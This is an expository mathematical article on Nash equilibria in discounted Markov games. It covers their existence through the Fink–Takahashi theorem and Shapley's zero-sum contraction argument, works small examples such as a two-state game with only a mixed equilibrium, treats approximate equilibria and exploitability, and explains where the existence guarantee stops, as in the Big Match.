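# Nash equilibria in Markov games: existence, uniqueness, and why learning agents reach only approximate ones

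## What is a Nash equilibrium of a Markov game?

A Markov game models several decision makers who act over time in a shared environment. At each step the environment is in one of several states, and every player chooses an action. The state and the players' actions together determine what each player receives and how likely each state is to come next. Game theorists usually call the model a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley defined it in 1953, and according to *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015), it was the first general dynamic model of a game. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) lists applications including pricing, fisheries and the choice of plays in American football. The model also underlies multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error in an environment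 that contains other learners.

A Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950, is a choice of one policy for each player such that no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a game that ends after one move, a change affects only the immediate payoff. In a Markov game, it also affects which states the player reaches later, and so the rewards that follow. The definition therefore needs a way to add up future rewards and a way to find the best a player can do against the others over the whole game.

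### The model

A finite Markov game consists of

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- a finite set of states;
- for each player i and state s, a finite set of actions that the player can take there;
- a reward Rᵢ(s, a) for each player i, where a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the joint action, one action per player;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that state s′ follows when the players take joint action a in state s;
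- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1.

All players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. They receive their rewards, the environment draws the next state from T, and play continues forever. The game is called "Markov" because the next state depends on the current state and joint action, not on earlier play. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent in a changing environment. A Markov game with one state is an ordinary game that the same players repeat forever.

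A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. A reward of 1 at every step forever therefore adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 4 when γ = 3/4.

### Policies and values

A policy is a player's rule for choosing actions. Under a stationary policy πᵢ, player i's action probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the time or earlier play. A stationary policy is deterministic, or pure, if it always chooses the same action in a given state. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. A profile π is a list of policies, one per player.

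Under a stationary profile, player i's value from state s is the expected discounted total of its rewards:

Vᵢ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ], starting from s₀ = s.

Two equations that refer to each other are handier for calculation:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′)

Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Qᵢ(s, a)

Qᵢ(s, a) is player i's immediate reward for joint action a in state s, plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The players randomise independently, so π(a | s) is the product of their separate action probabilities. Substituting the first equation into the second gives one linear equation per state, with as many unknowns as equations, so a fixed profile can be evaluated by solving a linear system. Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, gives the solution as a matrix formula, which in this notation is V = (I − γP)⁻¹r. Here P holds the transition probabilities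 between states under the profile, and r holds the expected immediate rewards.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) and *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) multiply these values by 1−γ, which makes each value a weighted average of rewards. Deng and colleagues leave the factor out. For example, when γ = 3/4, a value of 4 without the factor becomes 1 with it. The same conversion applies to how much a player could gain.

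Stationary policies are easy to store and analyse, but they rule out some important behaviour. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. The game has only one state, so a stationary policy is a fixed probability of cooperating. Against any such policy, defection gives a higher payoff at every step, so the only stationary equilibrium is for both players to always defect.

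One bit of memory can change the outcome. Under the grim trigger policy, a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Against this policy, steady cooperation earns 3/(1−γ), while defecting earns 5 now and at most 1 at every later step. Cooperation does at least as well whenever γ is 1/2 or more, so two grim triggers are then in equilibrium and both players cooperate throughout.

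### Why fixed opponents leave a single-agent problem

Suppose that every player except i commits to a stationary policy. For player i the others are now a part of the environment, since in each state they act with probabilities that never change. Write a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone but player i. Averaging over those actions gives a reward and a set of transition probabilities that depend on player i's action alone:

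R̂ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

T̂ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s′ | s, (aᵢ, a₋ᵢ))

Both sums are over all combinations a₋ᵢ. R̂ᵢ and T̂ᵢ, together with the states and the discount factor, make up an MDP in which player i is the only decision maker. A best response is a policy that earns a player the most possible against fixed policies of the others. Player i's best responses are exactly the optimal policies of this MDP.

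The theory of MDPs then gives a strong result, which Neyman credits to David Blackwell: some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic, and it is optimal from every starting state at once. The proof is short. Look for numbers w(s), one per state, that satisfy

w(s) = max over aᵢ of [ R̂ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ Σₛ′ T̂ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) w(s′) ].

The right-hand side maps one list of numbers to another. If two lists differ by at most d in every entry, their images differ by at most γd. Because γ is below 1, the map has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point. A player who always picks an action that attains the maximum earns exactly w(s) in expectation. No other policy earns more, however much memory or randomness it uses. At each step, the expected value of its reward plus γ times the w of the next state is at most the w of the current state. Multiplying the inequality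 for step t by γ^t, counting from t = 0, and summing over all steps cancels every w term except the first, so the policy's expected total discounted reward is at most w(s).

A player whose opponents use stationary policies cannot do better by using memory or randomness. A profile of stationary policies is therefore a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching alone to a deterministic stationary policy.

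The same equivalence holds for opponents with finite memory if the state includes what they remember. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.6, the opponent plays tit-for-tat, repeating the other player's last move. The state is the opponent's next move, so the MDP has two states and two actions. The optimal policy alternates between defecting and cooperating. Its value is 7.81 from the state where the opponent is about to cooperate, compared with 7.5 for always cooperating. The equivalence requires the opponents' policies to stay fixed. If they change while player i is learning, R̂ᵢ and T̂ᵢ also change, so player i no longer has one fixed MDP to solve.

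### Equilibrium, and how to check for it

A stationary Nash equilibrium is a profile of stationary policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others from every state. In symbols, for every player i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

Economists call this a Markov perfect equilibrium. Every finite discounted Markov game has at least one, as Fink and Takahashi proved in the 1960s.

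The MDP view makes it easy to check whether a known profile is a Nash equilibrium of a known game. For each player, we build the MDP that the others' policies induce, solve it, and compare the optimal values with the player's current values. We can solve the MDP by linear programming, since the optimal values are the smallest numbers w(s) that satisfy w(s) ≥ R̂ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ Σₛ′ T̂ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) w(s′) for every state and action. In a game with 20 states and two actions per player in each, a player has 2²⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million, but the linear program has only 20 unknowns and 40 constraints. Checking a profile takes one such program per player. Finding a profile that passes the check is harder, because each player's program depends on the other players' policies.

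There is an even simpler test for an exact equilibrium. The values of the profile determine the value of each action a player can take in each state, averaged over what the others do. The profile is an equilibrium exactly when every action that a player uses with positive probability has the highest value available to that player in that state. Hansen and Nie call this condition one-step optimality. It implies that a player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must be indifferent between them, which helps when solving games by hand.

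Computed policy profiles rarely satisfy the exact definition, so the theory also uses an approximate one. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε from any starting state by changing only its own policy. Deng and colleagues prove that if changing the action at a single state never raises a player's value there by more than ε, then changing the whole policy never raises it by more than ε/(1−γ). The second bound is larger because small gains at each step can add up, and they can add up to more when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ) is 100.

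Exploitability combines the possible gains into one number. *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, a 2025 paper on tree search in Markov games, defines it as the sum over all players of what each could gain by switching to a best response, and calls it the Nash gap or NashConv. The sum is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats two-player zero-sum games, gives each player a separate exploitability, which is the value of the game to that player (what the player gets at equilibrium) minus what the player's policy earns against a best-responding opponent. The two players' exploitabilities add up to the same total, because the value of the game cancels out, and this total is also called the duality gap. A published exploitability figure can therefore refer to one player or to both, and the two figures may differ by a factor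 of two or more.

The rewards that players earn against each other are no substitute for this measure. Garrido-Merchán works through a zero-sum game with γ = 0.9 that alternates between two small matrix games. Under one policy profile, the row player earns 6.71 from the first state, compared with 4.74 at equilibrium, because the column player's policy is poor. Against a best response, the same row policy would earn about −1.26.

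A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a joint distribution over play, which may correlate the players' actions, such that no player gains by switching in advance to a policy of its own while the others keep following the distribution. It is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, which also requires the players to randomise independently.

### The two-state game

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, constructed a game with two players and two states that has no equilibrium in deterministic policies and is small enough to solve by hand. Player 1 chooses in state 1, and player 2 chooses in state 2. The player choosing can *keep*, which leaves the game in the same state, or *send*, which moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4.

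| State | Who chooses | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Player 1 gets its highest reward, 3 per step, in state 2, but only player 2 can keep the game there. Player 2 gets 1 per step for doing so and 3 each time player 1 sends.

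If both players always keep, player 1 collects 1 at every step in state 1, for an unnormalised value of 4. In state 2 it would collect 3 at every step, for a value of 12. Sending in state 1 gives player 1 nothing now and a discounted future value of 3/4 × 12 = 9. Since 9 is greater than 4, player 1 switches to send.

Player 2 is still keeping, which gives it a value of 4 from state 2. If it sends instead, the game alternates between the states, and player 2 gets 0 on leaving state 2 and 3 when player 1 sends the game back. Its value x from state 2 then satisfies x = 3/4 × (3 + 3/4 × x), so x = 36/7, or about 5.14. This is more than 4, so player 2 switches to sending.

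When both players send, player 1 earns 0 forever. It would earn 4 from state 1 by keeping, so it switches back to keeping. Player 2 is still sending, which takes the game to state 1, where it stays and player 2 earns 0. Player 2 would earn 4 by keeping in state 2, so it also switches back, and both players are keeping again, as at the start. In each of the four deterministic profiles, one player has a reason to switch, and the switches form a cycle.

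No pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium of this game. Because each comparison above is strict, the only best response to a deterministic policy is also deterministic. Both players must therefore randomize in equilibrium, which requires each to be indifferent between their two actions. Let p be the probability that player 1 sends in state 1, and q the probability that player 2 sends in state 2.

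Keeping for ever is worth 4 to player 1, so if player 1 is indifferent between keeping and sending in state 1, then V₁(1) = 4. Sending must also be worth 4, so 3/4 × V₁(2) = 4 and V₁(2) = 16/3. In state 2, player 1 gets 3 + 3/4 × 16/3 = 7 if player 2 keeps and 3/4 × 4 = 3 if player 2 sends. If player 2 sends with probability q, then 7(1−q) + 3q = 16/3, which gives q = 5/12.

The same steps for player 2 give V₂(2) = 4 and V₂(1) = 16/3. In state 1, player 2 gets 3/4 × 16/3 = 4 if player 1 keeps and 3 + 3/4 × 4 = 6 if player 1 sends, so 4(1−p) + 6p = 16/3 and p = 2/3. Player 1 therefore sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12. This is the only stationary equilibrium because each equation has one solution.

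Each player's equilibrium probability is the one that makes the other player indifferent between their actions. Player 1's own payoffs don't affect the 2/3, and at the equilibrium player 1 would do just as well with any other probability. But p must be 2/3, because any other value would give player 2 a reason to change strategy. This is also why, as Zinkevich and colleagues proved, the Q-values of such a game don't contain enough information to recover its equilibrium policy. Learning methods that compute the policy from Q-values alone therefore fail on such games.

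Random play usually keeps an opponent guessing, as in poker. Zinkevich and colleagues point out how odd it is that the two-state game requires it, since only one player moves at a time and everyone sees everything. According to Hansen and Nie, Shapley had already noted that deterministic stationary policies are enough in turn-taking two-player zero-sum games. But the two-state game is general-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not equal the other's loss.

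The phrase "from every state" in the definition matters in this example. Suppose that play always begins in state 1 and that an equilibrium only has to hold from there. Let player 1 keep and player 2 send. The game never leaves state 1, so player 2 gets 0 whatever it would do in state 2. Player 1 gets 4 by keeping and would get 0 by sending. Neither can gain by changing policy, so the profile is an equilibrium from state 1. It is not an equilibrium from state 2, because player 2 could get 4 there by keeping. The weaker definition therefore allows policies with actions that no player would want to take if the game reached the states where they apply.

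### A profile close to the equilibrium

Suppose a learning procedure or a rounding error leaves the players at p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 instead of 0.667 and 0.417. Solving the linear equations for this profile gives player 1 a value of 4.12 from state 1 and 5.52 from state 2. Player 2's values are 5.04 from state 1 and 3.84 from state 2.

The next step is to solve each player's MDP. Each player has only two deterministic policies, so this means comparing two values. Against q = 0.4, player 1 would get 4 from state 1 by always keeping and 4.154 by always sending, so its best response is to send, for a gain of about 0.03. Against p = 0.6, player 2 would get 4 from state 2 by always keeping and 3.72 by always sending, so its best response is to keep, for a gain of 0.16. Each player gains less from the state where it does not choose, 0.02 for player 1 and 0.10 for player 2. The largest gain is 0.16,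 so the profile is a 0.16-Nash equilibrium.

The one-step bound is nearly as informative and takes less computation. In state 2, player 2 gets a value of 3.88 from keeping, 3.78 from sending and 3.84 from the mixture. The best single change of action therefore gains 0.04, and the bound is 0.04/(1−γ) = 0.16, which equals the true gain. The bound is tight because a player 2 who keeps stays in state 2 and gains the advantage again at every step. For player 1, the one-step gain is 0.02 and the bound is 0.08, more than twice the true gain of 0.034, because a player 1 who sends moves to a state where it cannot gain by changing its action.

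Each player's error lets the other player gain by deviating. Player 1's probability is off by 0.067, which lets player 2 gain 0.16. Player 2's probability is off by only 0.017, which lets player 1 gain 0.03. A small ε means that no player can gain much by changing only their own policy, but it does not by itself imply that the policies are close to those of an exact equilibrium.

The size of the approximation error also depends on how the players' gains are combined and scaled. Summing the two players' gains, as NashConv does, gives an exploitability of about 0.14 if play starts in state 1 and about 0.18 if it starts in state 2. Normalising the values reduces ε from 0.16 to 0.04. Hansen and Nie also assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and dividing this game's rewards by 3 to fit that range reduces ε further, to about 0.013.

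## Does every finite Markov game have a Nash equilibrium?

Every Markov game with finitely many players, states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. A. M. Fink and Masayuki Takahashi each published a proof in 1964. They built on John Nash's 1950 theorem about one-shot games, in which each player moves once, and Lloyd Shapley's 1953 theorem about two-player zero-sum Markov games. Fink's proof uses both a fixed point among policies, as Nash's did, and a fixed point among values, as Shapley's did.

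### Nash's theorem for one-shot games

In a one-shot game, each player has a finite list of actions and may randomise over them. A profile gives one strategy for each player. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines one profile as countering another if each player's strategy in the first earns that player the highest possible payoff against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. One can prove that an equilibrium exists by mapping each profile to the set of profiles that counter it and finding a profile that belongs to its own set.

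Matching pennies illustrates this map. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show heads. Player 1's best response is p = 1 when q is above 1/2 and p = 0 when q is below 1/2. At q = 1/2, every p does equally well. Player 2's best response is q = 0 when p is above 1/2 and q = 1 when p is below 1/2. At p = 1/2, every q does equally well. The only pair in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's is p = q = 1/2.

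Nash used a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani had proved in 1941. Let X be a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set in finite-dimensional Euclidean space, where convex means that X contains the line segment between any two of its points. Let Φ assign to each point x in X a nonempty convex subset Φ(x) of X. Suppose Φ has a closed graph, meaning that if points xₙ approach x, points yₙ approach y, and each yₙ lies in Φ(xₙ), then y lies in Φ(x). Then some point x lies in its own set Φ(x).

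Mixed strategy profiles meet these conditions. They form a closed, bounded, convex set. A player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so a mixture of two best responses is also a best response, and each set Φ(x) is convex. Payoffs vary continuously with the profile, so the graph of Φ is closed. Matching pennies has no equilibrium if players cannot randomise. The theorem does not apply in that case because the set of four deterministic profiles is not convex.

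*Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of Nash's theorem in the proof language Lean. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the special case of Kakutani's theorem in which each Φ(x) is a single point.

A proof that every finite Markov game has a Nash equilibrium has to work with policies in which players randomise afresh at each visit to a state. Nash's theorem applies directly if each player instead chooses a whole deterministic stationary policy at the start. There are finitely many of these, so an equilibrium in lotteries over them exists, but it may not be an equilibrium of the Markov game, where players can react to earlier moves. Suppose two players repeat matching pennies forever with γ = 3/4, and player 2 flips a coin once to choose between always heads and always tails. If player 1 must also commit in advance, its expected total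 is 0. If player 1 can remember the first step, it can win every later step, for an expected total of 3/4 + 9/16 + … = 3.

### Shapley's theorem for two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum one-shot game, all equilibria give the same payoffs. Player 1's expected payoff in equilibrium is called the value of the game. Player 1 can guarantee itself at least this much on average, and player 2 can keep player 1 from averaging more. We write val(A) for the value of the game in which matrix A lists player 1's payoffs.

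Shapley reduced a zero-sum Markov game to one such matrix game per state. Suppose that w(s′) is what player 1 can expect in total when play starts from state s′. The current step in state s is then a one-shot game in which actions a and b pay player 1

R(s, a, b) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a, b) w(s′).

We write Aₛ[w] for this matrix. If the numbers w are correct, then w(s) = val(Aₛ[w]) in every state. Otherwise, we can use the values val(Aₛ[w]) as the next guess.

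Raghavan works through an example with γ = 1/2 in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*. In state 1 each player has two actions. If both choose their first action, player 1 receives 3 and the game stays in state 1. If both choose their second, player 1 receives 1 and the game stays. If they choose differently, player 1 receives 0 and the game moves permanently to state 2, which pays nothing and is therefore worth 0. If we guess that state 1 is worth w, the matrix of player 1's payoffs there, including discounted future value, has 3 + w/2 and 1 + w/2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A matrix with positive numbers a and b on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has value ab/(a + b), and both players choose their first action with probability b/(a + b).

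The iteration starts at w = 0, where the diagonal entries are 3 and 1, so the value is 3/4. With w = 3/4, the entries become 27/8 and 11/8, and the value is 297/304, or about 0.977.

| Round | Diagonal entries | Value of state 1 | Distance from the limit | Probability of the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 1 | 0.750 | 0.320 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 3.375 and 1.375 | 0.977 | 0.093 | 0.289 |
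| 3 | 3.488 and 1.488 | 1.043 | 0.027 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.522 and 1.522 | 1.063 | 0.008 | 0.302 |
| Limit | 3.535 and 1.535 | 1.070 | 0 | 0.303 |

The limit is (2√13 − 4)/3. Each round leaves less than a third of the previous error.

The guesses converge in every such game because each round is a contraction. If every entry of a matrix changes by at most d, its value changes by at most d, because player 1 can keep its old optimal strategy and lose at most d, and player 2 can do the same. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the entries of their matrices differ by at most γd, because the transition probabilities add up to 1. The new values therefore also differ by at most γd. So the map from old guess to new guess has exactly one fixed point, w*, and repeated rounds approach it from any start. The previous section used the same argument for a single player, with a maximum in place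 of the value of a matrix.

We still have to show that the players can secure w*. Suppose player 1 uses an optimal strategy of the matrix game Aₛ[w*] in each state s. Whatever player 2 does, player 1's expected reward now plus γ times the expected w* of the next state is at least the w* of the current state. Summing these inequalities with discounting, as in the single-player case, shows that player 1 earns at least the w* of the starting state. By the same argument, player 2 can hold player 1 to that amount, so the two stationary policies are best responses to each other.

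In Shapley's own model, the game has no discount factor but ends after each step with probability at least c > 0, as *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) explains. If no single payoff exceeds M in size, the expected total cannot exceed M/c, and each round multiplies errors by at most 1 − c. The two versions are equivalent because a reward received only if the game survives t steps, each with probability γ, has the same expected value as a reward discounted by γᵗ.

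### Why the zero-sum argument does not extend

Nash observed that different equilibria of a general-sum game can give the players different payoffs, so a one-shot game no longer has a single value to pass back to the earlier step. Even when there is only one equilibrium, a small change in the game can change its payoffs a lot. Suppose player 1 chooses left or right and player 2 has no choice. Left gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and player 2 a payoff of 10. Right gives player 1 a small payoff δ and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 1 goes left if δ is −0.01 and right if δ is 0.01, so this small change in δ lowers player 2's payoff from 10 to 0. In a Markov game, δ could come from a guess about the future. A change of 0.02 in that guess would then change the next guess by 10, so the update is not a contraction.

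In *Discounted Stochastic Games*, Sorin uses contraction on the values for the zero-sum case and Kakutani's theorem on the policies for the general case. The general proof uses contraction only for the problem each player faces when the others' policies are fixed.

### Fink's proof

*Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) has players minimise costs, each with its own discount factor. The proof is the same when players maximise rewards with a shared discount factor γ.

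Let x be any profile of stationary policies. For player i, the others' policies in x define an MDP with averaged rewards R̂ᵢ and transitions T̂ᵢ. Its optimal values are the unique fixed point of a contraction, as the previous section showed. Let βᵢ(s) be player i's optimal value from state s, and let β(x) be the list of these values for all players and states. If every reward has absolute value at most M, every value in the list has absolute value at most M/(1−γ).

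Now use these values to score each action:

gᵢ(s, aᵢ) = R̂ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ Σₛ′ T̂ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) βᵢ(s′).

Let φ(x) be the set of profiles in which every player, in every state, puts all its probability on actions with the highest score. These profiles counter x, in Nash's sense. The set is never empty, because a finite list of scores has a highest one. It is convex, because if two policies use only top-scoring actions, so does any mixture of their probabilities.

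Scoring one step at a time makes convexity easy to prove. The scores treat the future as fixed numbers, so they are linear in a player's own probabilities and Nash's argument applies. That argument fails for the total value of a stationary policy, which is not linear because changing the probabilities also changes how often the game visits each state. In the two-state game with q = 0.4, for instance, player 1 gets 4 from state 1 by always keeping and 4.154 by always sending. Sending with probability 0.6 gives 4.12, but the weighted average of those two values is 4.09.

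The closed graph is the hardest condition to prove. We first show that the optimal values β(x) vary continuously with x. Take a nearby profile x′, and let D be the largest difference between corresponding entries of β(x) and β(x′). Each list is the fixed point of its own profile's contraction. Applying the contraction of x to both lists gives results that differ by at most γD. Replacing x by x′ in the second calculation changes its result by at most some small η, because the averaged rewards and transitions are nearly the same. So D ≤ γD + η, which gives D ≤ η/(1−γ). As x′ approaches x, η goes to zero, and so does D.

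The scores therefore also vary continuously with x. Suppose that xₙ approaches x, yₙ approaches y, and each yₙ is in φ(xₙ). If y put positive probability on an action that scores below the best against x, then for large n that action would also score below the best against xₙ, and yₙ would also give it positive probability. That contradicts yₙ being in φ(xₙ), so y is in φ(x).

All of Kakutani's conditions hold, so some profile x* lies in φ(x*). In x*, every player uses only actions that score highest against the others' policies. By the theory of MDPs, a player who does this earns its optimal value βᵢ(s) from every state. Each policy in x* is therefore a best response to the rest, so x* is a stationary Nash equilibrium.

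Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, calls his proof closely related to Fink's. It covers more games because players may choose from a continuous range, such as all prices between 0 and 100, as long as the rewards and transition probabilities are continuous in their choices. Takahashi combines guessed values and policies into one list and applies a generalisation of Kakutani's theorem to it, so he does not have to prove separately that optimal values are continuous in the policies.

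Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, gives a shorter proof using Brouwer's theorem. It defines an action's advantage as the amount by which its Q-value, averaged over the other players' actions, exceeds the state's value under the current profile, or zero if it does not. For each player in each state, a map adds each action's advantage to its probability, then divides by 1 plus the sum of the advantages so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The map is continuous, so it has a fixed point, where every advantage is zero. A state's value is the average over the actions in use, so at least one of those actions is no better than average and has zero advantage. If another action had a positive advantage, the division would reduce the first action's probability, and the point would not be fixed. Since every advantage is zero, each player's values solve the MDP it faces when the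 others' strategies are fixed, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

### What each assumption does

Finitely many actions guarantee that a best response exists. Suppose instead that a player can name any positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n. A larger number always gives a higher payoff, so φ(x) is empty and the proof fails at its second step. Fink notes that the contraction still works with any number of actions, but with infinitely many, a player can only be sure of getting within any chosen ε > 0 of the best possible value.

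Randomisation makes the set of profiles convex. If players could use only deterministic policies, φ could map every profile to some other profile and so have no fixed point, as in matching pennies.

Discounting keeps the totals finite and makes the optimal values continuous in the policies. Suppose player 1 receives reward 0 in state A and reward 1 at every step in state B, which the game never leaves. In A, player 2 lets the game move to B with probability e at each step. With long-run average reward, A would have value 1 for every positive e, however small, and 0 at e = 0. The closed-graph argument fails at such a jump. With discounting, the normalised value of A is γe/(1 − γ + γe), which shrinks smoothly to 0 as e does. At γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01 it is about 0.08. In the estimate above, the jump corresponds to the factor 1/(1−γ) becoming infinite at γ = 1.

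With finitely many players and states, the strategy profiles lie in a finite-dimensional space, where every sequence in a closed and bounded set has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set. Fink's argument also covers countably infinitely many states if the rewards are bounded.

*Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences* (2019) uses the same proof outline for players who care about risk as well as expected cost. It shows that the update for fixed opponents' strategies is a contraction, that costs are continuous, and that the conditions of Kakutani's theorem hold.

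### Deviations that use memory

The proof compares only stationary policies, but a player in a Markov game can also base its actions on the history of play. For example, it could wait for a pattern in the others' play or change its behavior after 50 steps. The policies x* are still an equilibrium when such deviations are allowed, because the others' policies in x* are stationary and, as the previous section showed, memory doesn't help a player against stationary opponents. Farina therefore states the Fink–Takahashi theorem for deviations to any policy, "not necessarily Markovian".

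A stationary equilibrium is thus a Nash equilibrium of the full game, where players' actions may depend on the entire history. The game can also have non-stationary equilibria, such as the grim-trigger equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which both players prefer to the only stationary one.

### When players need to randomise

Infinitely repeated matching pennies is a Markov game with one state, and it has no equilibrium in deterministic stationary policies. The existence theorem therefore has to allow mixed stationary policies.

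Both players have optimal deterministic policies in turn-based zero-sum games. In these games, at most one player has a real choice in each state, as in chess. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) explains that in the one-player case, Shapley's matrix has only one column, so player 1 can pick the largest entry. In a turn-based game, every state's matrix has a single column or a single row, so its value is the largest or smallest entry, respectively, and a deterministic choice achieves it. Shapley's argument then shows that these choices form a pair of optimal policies.

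The two-state game is also turn-based, but it is general-sum, so tie-breaking matters. In a zero-sum game, when the player who moves is indifferent between two actions, the opponent is too, so either action will do. In the two-state game, player 2 is not indifferent when player 1 is, so how player 1 breaks the tie in state 1 affects what player 2 prefers to do in state 2.

### Games that end after a fixed number of steps

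If everyone knows that the game will last exactly H steps, Nash's theorem is enough by itself, and the game does not need discounting. The method is backward induction, as Farina describes it:

1. Set every player's value after the last step to 0 in every state.
2. At the last step, treat each state as a one-shot game with that state's rewards. Pick a Nash equilibrium of each, which exists by Nash's theorem, and record what it pays each player.
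3. At the step before, add to each joint action's rewards the expected value of the next state, using the recorded payoffs. Pick an equilibrium of each of these games and record the payoffs.
4. Continue to the first step.

No player can gain by deviating at any step, because each choice is a best response given what follows. The resulting policies depend on the state and the number of steps left, so they are usually not stationary. In Raghavan's example, both players choose their first action with probability 0.25 on the last step and 0.289 with two steps left, and this probability approaches the stationary 0.303 as the horizon grows. Shapley's iteration from w = 0 is backward induction with discounting, so round n in the table gives the value of the game with n steps left.

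The same argument, letting the horizon grow, does not prove Fink's theorem, because in general-sum games the policies need not approach a limit. In the two-state game with γ = 3/4, both players keep when one step is left. With two steps left only player 1 sends, with three both send, with four only player 2 sends, and with five both keep again. The choices never settle on one pair, because a pair repeated at every longer horizon would be a deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the game has none.

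### What the theorem leaves open

Fink's theorem does not give a method for finding an equilibrium, because Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists without giving a procedure for reaching it. Repeating the map can move a probability away from its equilibrium value. For example, in the two-state game, applying Farina's map once to the profile p = 0.6, q = 0.4 lowers player 2's probability of sending from 0.4 to 0.385, which is further from the equilibrium value of 5/12. Computing an exact equilibrium is also formally hard, since *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) proves the problem complete for FIXP, a class of problems about computing exact fixed points of continuous functions.

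Shapley's proof contains a method for approximating the solution of a zero-sum game, though it can be slow. At γ = 0.99 the contraction guarantees only a 1% reduction in error per round, so it can take about 690 rounds to cut the error to a thousandth of its initial size. The method also can't reach the exact answer in Raghavan's example. All the numbers that define that game are rational, but its value and optimal probabilities involve √13, which no finite sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can produce from rational numbers.

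The theorem also does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. The contraction in Shapley's proof makes the values of a zero-sum game unique, though several policies may achieve them. Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but does not limit how many there are. For example, suppose that two players choose left or right at every step and each receives 1 when they match. With γ = 3/4, it is a stationary equilibrium for both to always choose left, and another for both to always choose right, each worth 4 to each player. A third is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities, which is worth 2 to each.

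## Where does the existence guarantee stop?

Fink's theorem assumes that γ is below 1, that there are finitely or countably many states, and that players may use any action probabilities in any state. Without discounting, even very small games can lack an exact equilibrium, and nobody knows whether approximate ones always exist for three or more players. Some games with a continuum of states, or with players limited to certain policies, have no stationary equilibrium, even an approximate one.

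### The Big Match

A player who cares about long-run average reward looks at the average of its first T rewards as T grows without limit, so any finite stretch of play counts for nothing. The standard example of what this changes is the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, describe it as a guessing game. In each round player 1 hides one or two pebbles, and player 2 guesses odd or even. While player 1 keeps hiding two, it wins the rounds in which player 2 guesses odd. The first time it hides one, the result of that round becomes the result of every later round. Hiding two pebbles therefore means continuing, and hiding one means stopping. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, player 1 receives:

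| | Player 2 guesses even | Player 2 guesses odd |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 now, and the game goes on | 1 now, and the game goes on |
| Stop | 1 in this and every later round | 0 in this and every later round |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average of 1/2 by flipping a coin in each round. With discounting, player 1 can also secure 1/2. To show this, we use normalised values and assume that the undecided game is worth 1/2. Continuing is then worth γ/2 against an even guess and 1 − γ/2 against an odd one. If player 1 stops with probability p, it earns p + (1−p)γ/2 against even and (1−p)(1 − γ/2) against odd. The two are equal at p = (1−γ)/(2−γ), where both are 1/2, which matches the assumed value.

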